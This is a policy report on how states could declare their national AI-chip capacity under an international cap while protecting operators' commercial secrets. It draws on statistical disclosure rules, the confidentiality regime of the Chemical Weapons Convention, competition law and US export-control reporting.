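Operators and local authorities have tried to protect figures that seem much less revealing than a chip count. In 2021, the newspaper The Oregonian/OregonLive asked the city of The Dalles, Oregon, how much water Google's data centres there used. The city called the figure a trade secret and sued to prevent its release. In December 2022 it gave up and released the records, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. Such a figure has some commercial value because, in a data centre cooled by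 evaporating water, higher water use generally means more heat, and so more power.

Local officials also sign non-disclosure agreements with data-centre developers. In Pima County, Arizona, one of these agreements covered a large proposal called Project Blue. Residents learned in 2025 that Amazon Web Services was behind it, after the news site Arizona Luminaria obtained a county memo.

These cases show that companies value secrecy, but rivals may not always be the reason. A company may also want to avoid local opposition to its water and power use, or to buy land more cheaply by concealing its name. Google now publishes annual water figures for individual data-centre locations, which suggests that the figure for The Dalles was less damaging than the city had claimed. An agreement to hide a buyer's name is also much less useful once the buyer has the land and power it needs, so plans probably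 need stronger protection than completed buildings.

### What a declaration would newly expose

For each field in an inventory, the harm depends on how much outsiders already know:

| Field | What outsiders can already work out | What a declaration would add |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of a very large operator | An estimate, often with a wide range | The exact figure |
| Capacity of a small private operator | Usually very little | Nearly everything |
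| Location of a large site | Usually known | Little |
| Location of a small site | Often unknown | The address |
| Chip types at a site | A guess from the owner's purchases | The exact mix |
| Interconnects | Rarely visible from outside | Which sites can train large models |
| Growth | New buildings and some permits | Chip counts every 90 days and notice of transfers |
| Customers at a site | Known for a few famous sites | The tenants, if the verifier asks for them |
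| Serial numbers | Nothing | Clues to purchases and production |

In the five-operator country, operator A would lose the least from a declaration of its total capacity and main addresses, because with 500,000 H100e it would already attract analysts, journalists and satellite researchers. D and E would lose more. D's southern site needs only about 55 megawatts, so it could easily be missing from a public database, and a private company of D's size may not publish accounts that outsiders could use to estimate its purchases. Exempting small operators would protect them, but it would also leave gaps in the declaration where a state could hide chips.

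## How far can totals hide individual firms?

A state can protect its operators by declaring only the total number of chips they have. A total hides individual firms well if there are many of them and none is much larger than the rest, but less well when a few firms own most of the chips, as they do in AI. Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish figures for an industry with only a few companies, and they have developed tests for whether a total is safe to release. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests and what an office can do when a total fails them.

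### Tests for a safe total

The easiest test is to count the firms behind a total. If only one operator owns a certain type of chip, the total for that type is its own holding. If two operators own it, each can subtract its own chips to learn how many the other has. Statistical offices therefore usually require at least three contributors. A higher minimum would make it harder for firms to pool their figures and expose another, but it is rarely useful, according to the handbook's chapter on business data, sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*. If 99 of the 100 firms behind a total publish their accounts, anyone can work out the last firm's figure. To prevent this with a minimum, an office would have to withhold every total with fewer than 101 firms behind it, which isn't reasonable.

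A count of contributing firms doesn't show whether one firm makes up nearly the whole total. The dominance rule addresses this by classing a total as unsafe if its *n* largest contributors account for more than *k*% of it. According to *Producing Safe Tables*, statistical offices quite often set *n* at 3 and *k* at 70%.

The p% rule is based on how closely a rival could estimate one firm's figure. The second-largest contributor can make the best estimate, because it can subtract its own large share from the total. The remainder is an upper limit on what the largest contributor has. The total is unsafe if this limit is less than *p*% above the true figure. If *X* is the total and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe when:

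*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

Suppose that the five-operator country sets *p* at 15. Subtracting A's 500,000 H100e and B's 250,000 from the national total leaves 250,000. This is above the threshold of 75,000, which is 15% of A's holding, so the total is safe. B can conclude only that A has at most 750,000 H100e, which is 50% more than A actually has.

The country might also publish a total for each type of chip. Suppose only three operators have bought a newly released chip, and A has 120,000 H100e of it, B has 60,000 and C has 10,000. Excluding A and B leaves only C's 10,000, which is below the threshold of 18,000, so this total is unsafe. B can subtract its own 60,000 from the total of 190,000 and conclude that A has at most 130,000, which is only 8% above A's actual amount.

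| Test | National total | New chip type |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | Safe (5) | Safe (3) |
| Three largest have at most 70% | Unsafe (90%) | Unsafe (100%) |
| p% rule, with *p* = 15 | Safe (250,000 against 75,000) | Unsafe (10,000 against 18,000) |

Under the dominance rule, the country couldn't publish even its national total. That seems too strict, because if B and C pooled their figures, they would still overestimate A's holding by 20%. A dominance rule that looks only at the largest firm can also be too lax. sdcTools gives the example of a total of 100,000 in which the two largest firms hold 50,000 and 49,000. Both are far below a 90% limit, yet the second firm can estimate the first firm's figure to within 2%. The chapter recommends the p% rule instead.

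A total for the United States would probably pass the p% rule easily. The five largest American owners hold 71% of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks, and Google alone holds a quarter. Even if a second owner held as much as Google, the other three would hold about 21%, well above the threshold of less than 4%. Some of these chips are abroad, but the margin is wide enough that the total would probably still pass. The total for a small country with one or two large operators would fail at any value of *p*, so publishing only a national total would give those operators almost no protection.

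### What rivals already know

The p% rule assumes that B knows nothing about the smaller operators. If B can estimate their holdings, it can subtract those too. Suppose that B can estimate the combined 250,000 H100e of C, D and E to within 25%. Its estimate of A's holding is then off by at most 62,500, or 12.5%, so the national total is no longer safe at *p* = 15. An extended version of the rule covers this case. If a rival can estimate the smaller firms' combined figure to within *q*%, the total is unsafe when that figure is less than *p*/*q* times the largest firm's. Here the limit would be 15/25 of 500,000, or 300,000, which is more than the 250,000 that C, D and E hold.

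Outsiders currently know little about small operators, so they may not be able to make an estimate that accurate. But public databases of data centres are growing, so a total that is safe today could become unsafe even if nobody buys more chips.

A rival could also exploit the rule itself. If B knows that the state publishes only totals that pass at *p* = 15, it can infer that its upper limit for A is at least 15% too high. It can then divide 750,000 by 1.15 and lower the limit to about 652,000. sdcTools therefore considers it essential to keep *p* secret. Secrecy would be awkward in an international agreement, because a verifier would want to know why the state had left out a figure, and negotiators would have to put the value of *p* in a confidential annex.

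The state also has to apply the tests to owners instead of sites. Suppose a region has four data centres, with 50,000, 30,000, 30,000 and 20,000 H100e. If each had a different owner, the regional total of 130,000 would be safe. But if D owns the largest and A owns the other three, there are only two contributors, and D can work out that A has exactly 80,000.

Operators can agree to let the state publish a figure that would expose them. If A agreed in the case of the new chip, the state would only need to protect B and C. A could subtract its own 120,000 from the total and conclude that B has at most 70,000. That is 17% above B's true figure, so the state could publish the total. The rule in European foreign-trade statistics goes further, and companies get special protection only if they ask for it, because the tables are so detailed that the standard rules would remove a very large part of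 them. A large AI company that already publishes its capacity might not ask for protection.

### Comparing two totals

A rival can often learn more from two safe totals than from either one alone. Suppose the national total rises from 1,000,000 to 1,090,000 H100e in a quarter, and satellite images show only one new data centre, which belongs to A. Both totals pass the p% rule, but anyone can subtract one from the other and conclude that A's new site holds about 90,000 H100e. From the images alone, an analyst might have estimated its capacity at anywhere between 64,000 and 126,000 H100e.

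The subtraction gives only the net change. If C had retired 10,000 H100e in the same quarter, the total would have risen by 80,000 and the estimate for A would be too low. Rivals can partly correct for this because each knows how its own holdings changed. To be safe, the state would have to treat the change as a separate total and test it in the same way. In the original example, only A contributed to the change, so it fails the test.

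Totals with different cut-offs cause the same problem. If an agreement requires a total for all operators (1,000,000 H100e) and a domestic agency publishes one for operators above 50,000 H100e (970,000 H100e), the difference of 30,000 H100e is E's exact holding. This could easily happen by accident, because proposals for compute reporting already differ on the smallest cluster they cover. Whoever prepares the declaration would need to check it against everything else the government publishes about AI chips.

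### Withholding detail

Leaving out an unsafe figure isn't enough if readers can recover it from the others. Suppose that the country's chips fall into three groups:

| Chip type | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---:|
| New | 190,000 |
| Previous generation | 560,000 |
| Older | 250,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 |

If the state withholds only the figure for new chips, anyone can subtract the other two from the total and get 190,000. So the state has to withhold a second figure, even though it may be harmless on its own. If the state withholds the figure for older chips, readers know only that new and older chips add up to 440,000. A statistical office could withhold the total instead, but here the verifier needs the total to compare it with the cap.

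The verifier's check against sales records would be weaker. A chip maker may be able to confirm how many new chips it shipped to the country, but the verifier would have no declared figure to compare with that number.

A state can also publish figures for larger areas. In the region where A and D are the only operators, it could merge the total with that of a neighbouring region that has several other operators. Rivals would learn less about A, but inspectors would have a larger area to search and would find it harder to notice a missing site.

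Delaying the figures makes them less useful to rivals, who can't use a site that opened a year ago to predict where a company will bid next. Delay also makes a breach harder to catch. If the country has 1,000,000 H100e and keeps adding 90,000 a quarter, it will pass its cap of 1,200,000 within nine months. With a delay of a year, the verifier would still see 1,000,000 when the true total was 1,360,000. The state could give the verifier current figures and publish them a year later, which would protect operators from the public and most rivals but not from the verifier's own government.

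Publishing less often is a milder version of the same remedy. Over a full year, several operators are likely to open or close sites, so a change in the total is harder to attribute to one of them. But the verifier then has to wait longer to notice a sudden increase.

### Ranges, rounding and noise near a cap

The state could publish a less precise total. Hundepool and colleagues distinguish between methods that reduce the amount of information and methods that deliberately introduce errors. Giving a range or withholding a figure makes a declaration vaguer but keeps it true, whereas adding random noise usually makes the total false, which is awkward when a verifier has to check that the declaration is correct.

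All of these methods work poorly when a state is close to its cap. If the example country declares that it has between 1,000,000 and 1,250,000 H100e, the verifier can't tell whether it is under the cap of 1,200,000. If the parties instead agreed on a range that ends at the cap, such as "between 0 and 1,200,000", the declaration would be only a promise of compliance, and the verifier wouldn't know whether a hidden site with 50,000 H100e would put the country over its limit.

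Rounding has a similar effect. If the state rounds to the nearest 100,000, the rise from 1,000,000 to 1,090,000 appears as a rise to 1,100,000. Rivals can conclude only that the country added between 0 and 200,000 H100e, and the verifier can still see that the total is below the cap. If the state rounds to the nearest 500,000, both totals appear as 1,000,000, which hides A's new site completely. But the true total could then be as high as 1,250,000.

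Suppose instead that the state adds a random number between −100,000 and 100,000 to its total. The published figure could then be 100,000 too low, so the verifier can be sure of compliance only if that figure is at most 1,100,000. A country with 1,000,000 H100e will always meet this condition. A country with 1,150,000 will meet it only a quarter of the time, although it is also within the cap. A country with 1,250,000 will publish a figure below the cap a quarter of the time, although it has broken the agreement. In general, if the noise can be as large as *w* in either direction, a state can be certain of proving its compliance only if its total is at least 2*w* below the cap.

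The state can't avoid this by choosing the noise more cleverly, because rivals and the verifier want to detect changes of similar size. Noise large enough to hide D's 70,000 H100e from a competitor would also keep the verifier from noticing if the state left D out.

Repeated declarations also weaken the protection that noise provides. If the state draws new noise each quarter while the true total stays the same, rivals can average the published figures and get close to the truth. If it adds the same noise every time, rivals can cancel it out by subtracting one quarter's figure from the next. They would then learn that A's new site has 90,000 H100e as easily as if the state had added no noise.

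Rounding and noise are therefore better suited to a public version of the declaration, for cases where the verifier already has the exact total. If the state wants to hide the total from the verifier too, it needs a way to prove that the total is below the cap without revealing it.

### Production ranges in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical companies already declare their production in ranges. The Chemical Weapons Convention places toxic chemicals and their ingredients on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which served as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Each year, states declare every site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical. They also declare sites that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, with stricter rules for those containing phosphorus,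 sulfur or fluorine. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets these ranges:

| What the state declares | Ranges (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| Each Schedule 3 chemical at a site | 30–200; 200–1,000; 1,000–10,000; 10,000–100,000; above 100,000 |
| Other organic chemicals at a site | Under 1,000; 1,000–10,000; above 10,000 |
| Chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine at a plant | Under 200; 200–1,000; 1,000–10,000; above 10,000 |

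Most of these ranges are wide. A site that makes 11,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical falls in the same range as one that makes 99,000. But the boundary at 200 tonnes is also the level above which Schedule 3 sites are open to routine inspection, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, can tell from the range alone whether it may inspect a site.

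The ranges hide how much a company makes, but not who it is. States must declare the site's name, operator and exact address. The OPCW passes these details on to any member state that asks, but it doesn't have to pass on the Schedule 3 ranges. For Schedule 2 chemicals, which pose a greater risk, the convention requires exact quantities and each plant's production capacity, but again leaves these figures out of what other states receive.

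States also declare national totals for each Schedule 3 chemical, with imports and exports broken down by country. These are actual quantities, though the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) allows states to give them in kilotonnes. A compute agreement could combine ranges and totals in the same way. Suppose the example country published its exact total and placed each operator in a range of either 10,000–100,000 or 100,000–1,000,000 H100e. B would know that C has at least 100,000 and that D and E have at least 10,000 each, so it could lower its upper limit for A from 750,000 to 630,000. That limit is still 26% above A's true figure, so A would remain protected at *p* = 15.

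The exact total is necessary because the ranges alone are too wide for checking a cap. Their lower ends add up to 320,000 and their upper ends to 3,200,000. Ranges this wide work in the chemical treaty because it doesn't limit how much of a Schedule 3 chemical a country may make for peaceful purposes. Inspectors mainly check that a site's activities match its declaration and that the site isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous ones. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for describing individual sites in ranges, but not for declaring a total that has to stay below a limit.

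Ranges also reveal a lot when a firm moves from one to the next. If an operator enters the higher range between two quarterly declarations, its rivals know it has just passed 100,000 H100e. Annual declarations, like those in the chemical treaty, would make the timing less precise.

### Competition law

Competition authorities set their own limits on the data that rivals may share. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2023) lists capacity, costs, quantities, market shares and customers among the types of information that may be commercially sensitive. An inventory of AI chips would contain or reveal most of these.

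The guidelines are less strict about totals. Sharing them is unlikely to restrict competition if the data are difficult enough to link to particular companies, unless a few companies with a large share of the market take part. Even a total can help such a group to collude. The European Commission gives the example of a few firms that keep prices high and share a combined price figure. If the figure falls, they know that one of them has cheated, and they may all retaliate without finding out which. A quarterly total for AI chips could work in the same way. If A, B and C were all holding back, a sudden rise of 90,000 H100e would show that at least one of them had stopped.

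In past cases, the Commission has treated company data more than a year old as historical and therefore harmless to competition. The one-year threshold isn't a fixed rule, because firms in some markets rely on older data. An agreement that needs updates every 90 days couldn't benefit from this threshold unless the updates went only to the verifier.

A law that requires operators to report to their government is less of a problem than operators exchanging figures with each other. European competition law still applies where a regulation lets companies choose what to share. The guidelines advise companies to share no more than the regulation requires, to share less often, and to use totals or ranges where possible. Companies can also give their figures to an independent trustee, who checks them and returns only combined data.

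The United States used to give companies clearer limits. In 1996, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they would not normally challenge certain exchanges of price and cost data between health-care providers. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to come from at least five providers, none accounting for more than 25% of it. Companies in many other industries followed these limits too, according to Winston & Strawn's *No More Antitrust Safety Zones*. The example country has exactly five operators, but operator A's 50% share would have put the national total outside the limits.

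Companies can no longer rely on them. The Department of Justice withdrew the policy in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July, as the law firm Faegre Drinker reported at the time. The FTC considered much of it outdated and possibly too permissive about sharing information. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

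Law360 reported that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow development together, and that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging". Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for such cooperation, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Operators that wanted to compile a national total themselves could ask for such a letter before exchanging any figures.

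## How do governments protect business secrets in the figures they already collect?

A host state has to get figures from its operators before it can declare even a total. Governments have tried to collect similar data on chips, computing clusters and data centres, and companies have often resisted.

### Chip makers' stocks and customers

In September 2021, during a global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department sent a questionnaire to companies that make, sell or use chips. The department asked chip makers to report recent sales, delivery times and stocks for their main products, along with each product's three largest customers and their shares of its sales. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government could compel answers if too few companies responded.

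The request met strong objections in South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies would be giving this data to a foreign government. A buyer who knows that a supplier has months of unsold stock can hold out for a lower price, and a customer's orders can reveal its plans for new products. South Korea's trade minister brought up the scope of the request with US officials. Taiwan's TSMC said it would not hand over confidential customer data.

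When the US Commerce Department requested information on the chip supply chain in 2021, it let companies mark answers as confidential and file a separate public version. The large chip makers responded by the November deadline, but TSMC left out customer-specific data, and the South Korean companies reportedly did the same. In January 2022 the department said it had received more than 150 responses. It published combined findings, for example that chip users' median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days' in 2021.

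The compromise worked because the department was looking for bottlenecks, which it could find without a full list of customers. A verifier checking a cap can tolerate fewer gaps, because every unreported site makes the national total too low.

### Large computing clusters

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, proposed a rule much closer to a compute declaration. It would have required US companies to report every quarter on their most powerful computing clusters and on the training of very large AI models. The executive order behind the proposal called for companies to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

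The threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 101,000 H100e in 16-bit arithmetic. In the five-operator country, only A, B and C could have reached it, and only by concentrating their chips in one cluster. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds. With so few respondents, even combined figures could have revealed what individual companies reported, so the data would have needed protection inside the government.

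The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The act restricts the publication of answers that a company asks the government to keep confidential, and officials who wilfully break this rule can face up to a year in prison. BIS still asked for comments on how it should collect and store the data. Critics in industry and Congress argued that lawmakers had never meant the act to regulate AI. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule, so no storage arrangements were tested in practice.

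### Energy use

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires reports from operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power demand. A site with about 450 H100e would reach that level, at the 1.1 kilowatts per H100e estimated for OpenAI. Operators must report energy and water use, floor area and measures of server capacity, among other things.

The directive required operators to publish this information unless it was a trade secret. Industry groups wanted the figures for individual sites kept confidential, and the European Commission largely agreed. Under its 2024 rules, operators send their figures to a European database, the public sees totals for each country and for the EU, and the authorities must keep each site's data confidential.

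Critics object that this turns an exception for trade secrets into a general rule of secrecy. They can also appeal to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. It allows authorities to withhold information to protect a legitimate economic interest, but requires them to disclose information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. The dispute is partly about what counts as information on emissions. A site's electricity use affects emissions, but it also reveals roughly how many chips the site can run.

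Even with secrecy, reporting was incomplete. The Commission estimates that well under half of the data centres required to report in the first round did so. Some operators may have missed the new obligation or struggled to gather the data, so confidentiality alone is unlikely to get every site to report.

In January 2024, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, used an emergency procedure to demand data on cryptocurrency miners' electricity use, locations and machines. An industry group and the mining company Riot Platforms sued, arguing that there was no emergency and that the survey would force miners to reveal proprietary information. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, and within days the EIA agreed to stop it and destroy the data it had already received. A list of specialised processors by site is close to a compute inventory,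 although these machines were not AI chips.

The US Energy Information Administration began new pilot surveys of data centres in 2026. Few of the data centres it approached in an earlier voluntary pilot had taken part.

### A cap on chip exports to China

Since January 2026, the United States has also had a cap that depends on companies' confidential figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows the bureau to approve exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, whereas it previously presumed it would refuse them. One condition is that the total computing performance of a product exported to China or Macau is no more than 50% of the total for the same product shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The US total covers the period from the product's first commercial shipment in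 the United States to the date of the licence application.

For a single product, the condition comes down to counting chips. If *U* is the number shipped for US use, *C* the number already exported to China and *x* the number in the new application, then:

*C* + *x* ≤ *U*/2

Suppose a manufacturer has shipped 600,000 chips for US use and 200,000 to China. The limit is 300,000, so it can apply to export another 100,000.

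The exporter has to tell BIS how many units have gone to US customers and provide evidence that it meets the 50% limit. An outsider can't easily check the US figure, because Nvidia doesn't publish its sales of each chip by country. The manufacturer also has a reason to overstate the figure. If it claimed 660,000 US shipments instead of 600,000, it could send another 30,000 chips to China.

BIS says that it will routinely check the companies' statements "using any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule doesn't set out an audit procedure. Several records could help:

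- Exporters file details of shipments when goods leave the country, which gives BIS a count of chips sent to China.
- Licence applications for AI chips must include a purchase order or equivalent contract, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.
- Exporters must keep their records for five years, so BIS can compare their statements with invoices later.

These records are better for checking exports than for checking US shipments. A sale within the United States doesn't produce an export filing, so BIS has to rely on company accounts, delivery records or information from customers. Even an accurate invoice may not show where the chips will be used. A US company could buy chips through its American office and install them in Malaysia, and those chips shouldn't count as being for US use.

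An independent US laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves. It may test a representative sample, which it chooses itself, and confirms only that processing speed, memory bandwidth and other specifications don't exceed those in the application. In a compute inventory, these tests would verify the "H100e per chip" column but not the quantities. Apart from its fee, the laboratory must have no financial ties to the exporter or the buyer.

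*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Tang and Tran, 2026), reports that chips bound for China must pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the US government can charge a 25% tariff. That gives customs officials another chance to count them. But Tang and Tran doubt that US officials can enforce the rules on who uses the chips once they are in China, because buyers can redirect them or use shell companies to conceal who they are.

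The cap can also reveal the confidential figure behind it. Suppose it leaks that BIS rejected an application because the manufacturer had already sent China its full allowance of 300,000 chips. Anyone can double that number and conclude that US customers have bought about 600,000. A fixed cap like the one in the five-operator country reveals less when a state reaches it, because the limit is already public.

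The export cap is also easier to administer than a cap on a country's total capacity. BIS counts shipments of one product since its launch, so it doesn't need to know which chips still work or who owns them now. It also doesn't need to find chips that entered China illegally, because the calculation excludes them. A national declaration has to account for all three.

### Customer data under the export rules

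Under the January rule, exporters must also give BIS a list of certain intended remote users, meaning customers who would rent the chips over the internet. The list covers users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose headquarters or parent company is there. The exporter gets these names from the Chinese buyer, along with a description of how the buyer screens its customers and protects its site. A Chinese cloud company that wants the chips therefore has to reveal part of its customer list to the US government.

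Tang and Tran warn that such conditions raise a country's counterintelligence concerns and may encourage it to rely on its own chips. Each extra demand for data can therefore reduce the influence the controls are supposed to provide. Operators under a national declaration couldn't avoid reporting by changing supplier, but their government could refuse to join the agreement.

A second rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The draft treaty defines one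 H100e as 15,824 of these units, so the threshold is about 758 H100e.

A data centre operator now needs to know where its customers and their parent companies are based, and how much computing each one uses. It may also have to add up capacity at several sites, because the rule counts data centres as linked if they share work over a network. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop, is exempt. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that this exemption also comes with reporting requirements.

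The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent don't need a licence if the exporter reports the transaction. The US government could learn from these reports about American-owned chips in Singapore that Singapore's government has never counted. If Singapore later made a declaration, the United States could check it for omissions against its export records. Singapore might then worry that the United States knew more about its territory than Singapore itself did. BIS may still change its instructions for the reports.

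BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 2027, and a clerical error in a submission could easily reveal a secret. A company that includes confidential information must mark it, justify keeping it secret and supply a public version. The confidential file's name must begin with "BC" and the public file's name with "P". BIS will treat a file with neither prefix as public. It also encourages companies to print the redacted version and scan it, since readers can sometimes recover blacked-out text from a digital file.

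The November rule formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced. Morrison Foerster note that one surviving part is an exception for companies that make or store chips before delivery. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) requires companies that use the exception to be able to account for the number of controlled items entering and leaving each facility, and to update their records at least every six months. These records resemble an inventory, except that the companies keep them themselves and stop tracking the chips once they reach their final owner.

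Foreign operators can also trade information for easier access to chips. A 2024 programme lets approved data centres abroad receive US chips without a licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS might ask applicants for detailed information about their customers and security, and that the host country would have to give assurances to the US government. The export regulations list the names and locations of companies approved under the wider scheme, so an operator that joins may have to accept that these details become public.

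### What the law protects

*Handling of Confidential Information*, a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the main ways US law protects business data. It explains how NIST treats data from companies applying for chip-factory subsidies.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without authorisation. It covers a company's processes, operations, income and confidential statistics, which probably include most of a compute inventory. An official who leaks this information can lose their job, be fined or go to prison. But if Congress approved an agreement that required the government to send the inventory to a foreign verifier, the act wouldn't prevent it, because the law would authorise the disclosure.

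The Freedom of Information Act normally requires agencies to release records on request by the public. Exemption 4 lets them withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Exemption 3 covers information that another law makes secret. The law on chip subsidies contains a secrecy provision of this kind, and the main export control law has one for licence applications, though the Commerce Secretary can release that information if it is in the national interest. A new law on compute declarations could include a similar provision, so that operators wouldn't have to argue over each figure.

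Neither exemption stops the government from using the data. NIST may share subsidy applicants' information with the defence, energy, state and homeland security departments and with the director of national intelligence. It says it will share only what each agency needs for the subsidy programme. Federal employees who receive the information must follow the same secrecy laws, and contractors sign non-disclosure agreements. These measures guard against leaks, but they may not reassure an operator that is more worried about its own government than about its rivals.

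Statistical law offers stronger protection. When a US agency promises to use answers only for statistics, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act forbids it to use them against the company that gave them. An employee who wilfully discloses them faces up to five years in prison. Operators would probably answer more openly under such a promise, but the government couldn't use D's answers to prove that D had hidden chips. A declaration therefore needs a law that allows answers to be used to enforce the agreement but forbids other uses, such as taxation or industrial policy.

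Protection weakens further once the data leave the country. The Trade Secrets Act applies to US officials, and the Freedom of Information Act governs requests to US agencies, so neither law would punish a foreign official who passed an operator's figures to a competitor. EU treaty law requires EU officials to keep business information secret, even after they leave their posts, but it doesn't cover the staff of a foreign verifier.

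A domestic law can try to protect companies' data even after the government shares them outside the country. The 1998 act that applies the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States exempts companies' confidential data from freedom-of-information requests but lets the government give them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its secrecy provisions also cover OPCW staff. Staff of international bodies usually have legal immunity for their official work, so a prosecution may depend on their employer's consent. If a foreign government disclosed the data, the host state would mostly have to rely on the agreement itself and on the threat of withholding data in future.

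### China's figures

China already publishes national totals for computing capacity. Its industry ministry reported 90 exaFLOPS of "intelligent" computing capacity, mainly AI chips, at the end of 2024 and 788 exaFLOPS in June 2025 (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second). Capacity almost certainly didn't grow nearly ninefold in six months. The ministry probably changed the numerical precision at which it measured performance, since the same chip can do many more operations per second in 16-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic.

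If the later figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it corresponds to about 800,000 H100e. This is fairly close to the roughly one million that Epoch AI's estimates imply for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, although the dates differ and one figure covers a territory while the other covers companies. Declaring only a national total would therefore be a smaller change for China than listing operators. But the parties would have to agree on a unit. Otherwise, a state could appear to exceed its cap or stay within it by changing how it measures compute.

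Chinese law makes it harder for operators to send detailed figures abroad. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies need official approval before they give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies. They must also pass a security assessment before exporting "important data", which covers information whose misuse could endanger national security or the economy. It is unclear whether a cloud company's customer list or chip inventory would qualify, but the authorities could decide that either does.

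These restrictions could already complicate the January export rule, since a Chinese buyer may need its own government's permission to give the exporter the names BIS wants. Under a national declaration, the Chinese government could collect the inventory at home and decide what to send abroad. The verifier then couldn't check the figures directly with the operators unless the agreement gave it that right.

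## Who could be trusted to hold the full inventory?

A host state could hand its operators' figures to a custodian, which would check them and release only agreed facts. In the five-operator country, the custodian would receive all five rows, with the sites and serial numbers behind them. It would tell the verifier only that the total is 1,000,000 H100e, which is within the cap.

Operator D needs the custodian to keep D's secrets, and the verifier needs the custodian to be honest and competent because the verifier can't check the sum itself. The parties also have to limit how many facts the custodian gives out. Suppose the verifier knows that D has less than 128,000 H100e and may ask any number of yes-or-no questions, starting with "Does D have at least 64,000?" Each answer halves the range, so seven questions narrow it to a width of 128,000/2⁷, or 1,000 H100e.

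### Chemical companies' data

The OPCW has held confidential data on chemical companies since 1997. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows it to request only the minimum information it needs. Each member state decides which of its own data are confidential, and the OPCW's director-general can designate more. The annex gives companies no such right, so they depend on their governments to ask for protection.

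The OPCW's policy on confidentiality (1997) sets out three classification levels: Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. Officials choose a level by considering how much damage a disclosure could do, including to a commercial firm, and how much advantage it could give to a particular person or state (OPCW, *Confidentiality Supplement*, 2008). Both tests would suit a compute inventory, especially its customer lists and transfer notices.

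The annex also controls who sees the data. Employees have access only if they need it for their work, and the OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see that state's data. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years, and the ban on disclosing what they learned also continues after they leave. Inspectors may not record things they happen to see that are unrelated to the convention. Plans and photographs that they need only for one site can stay locked up there.

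The OPCW still routinely gives other member states the declarations they need to be sure that everyone is complying, apart from some production figures. Governments that receive confidential data must protect it at the level the OPCW has set and explain how they do so if asked. With 193 member states, many people outside the OPCW could leak a declaration.

A company harmed by an OPCW leak has little recourse. The director-general must investigate, can discipline the employee responsible and, in serious cases, can waive the employee's immunity so that a court can hear the case. A special commission considers disputes that involve both a state and the organisation. But under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. If the same rules applied to a compute custodian and one of its employees sold operator D's expansion plans to a rival, D couldn't claim compensation from the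 custodian. An agreement could fix this with a compensation fund paid for by the member states.

### Centrifuge halls

The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, has a similar duty. Its standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons requires it to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". It may not pass on what it learns to other states, apart from details that its governing board needs. A state can also keep especially sensitive design information within its borders if inspectors can return to examine it. In the United States, companies can request this treatment from the nuclear regulator, the NRC, which weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA.

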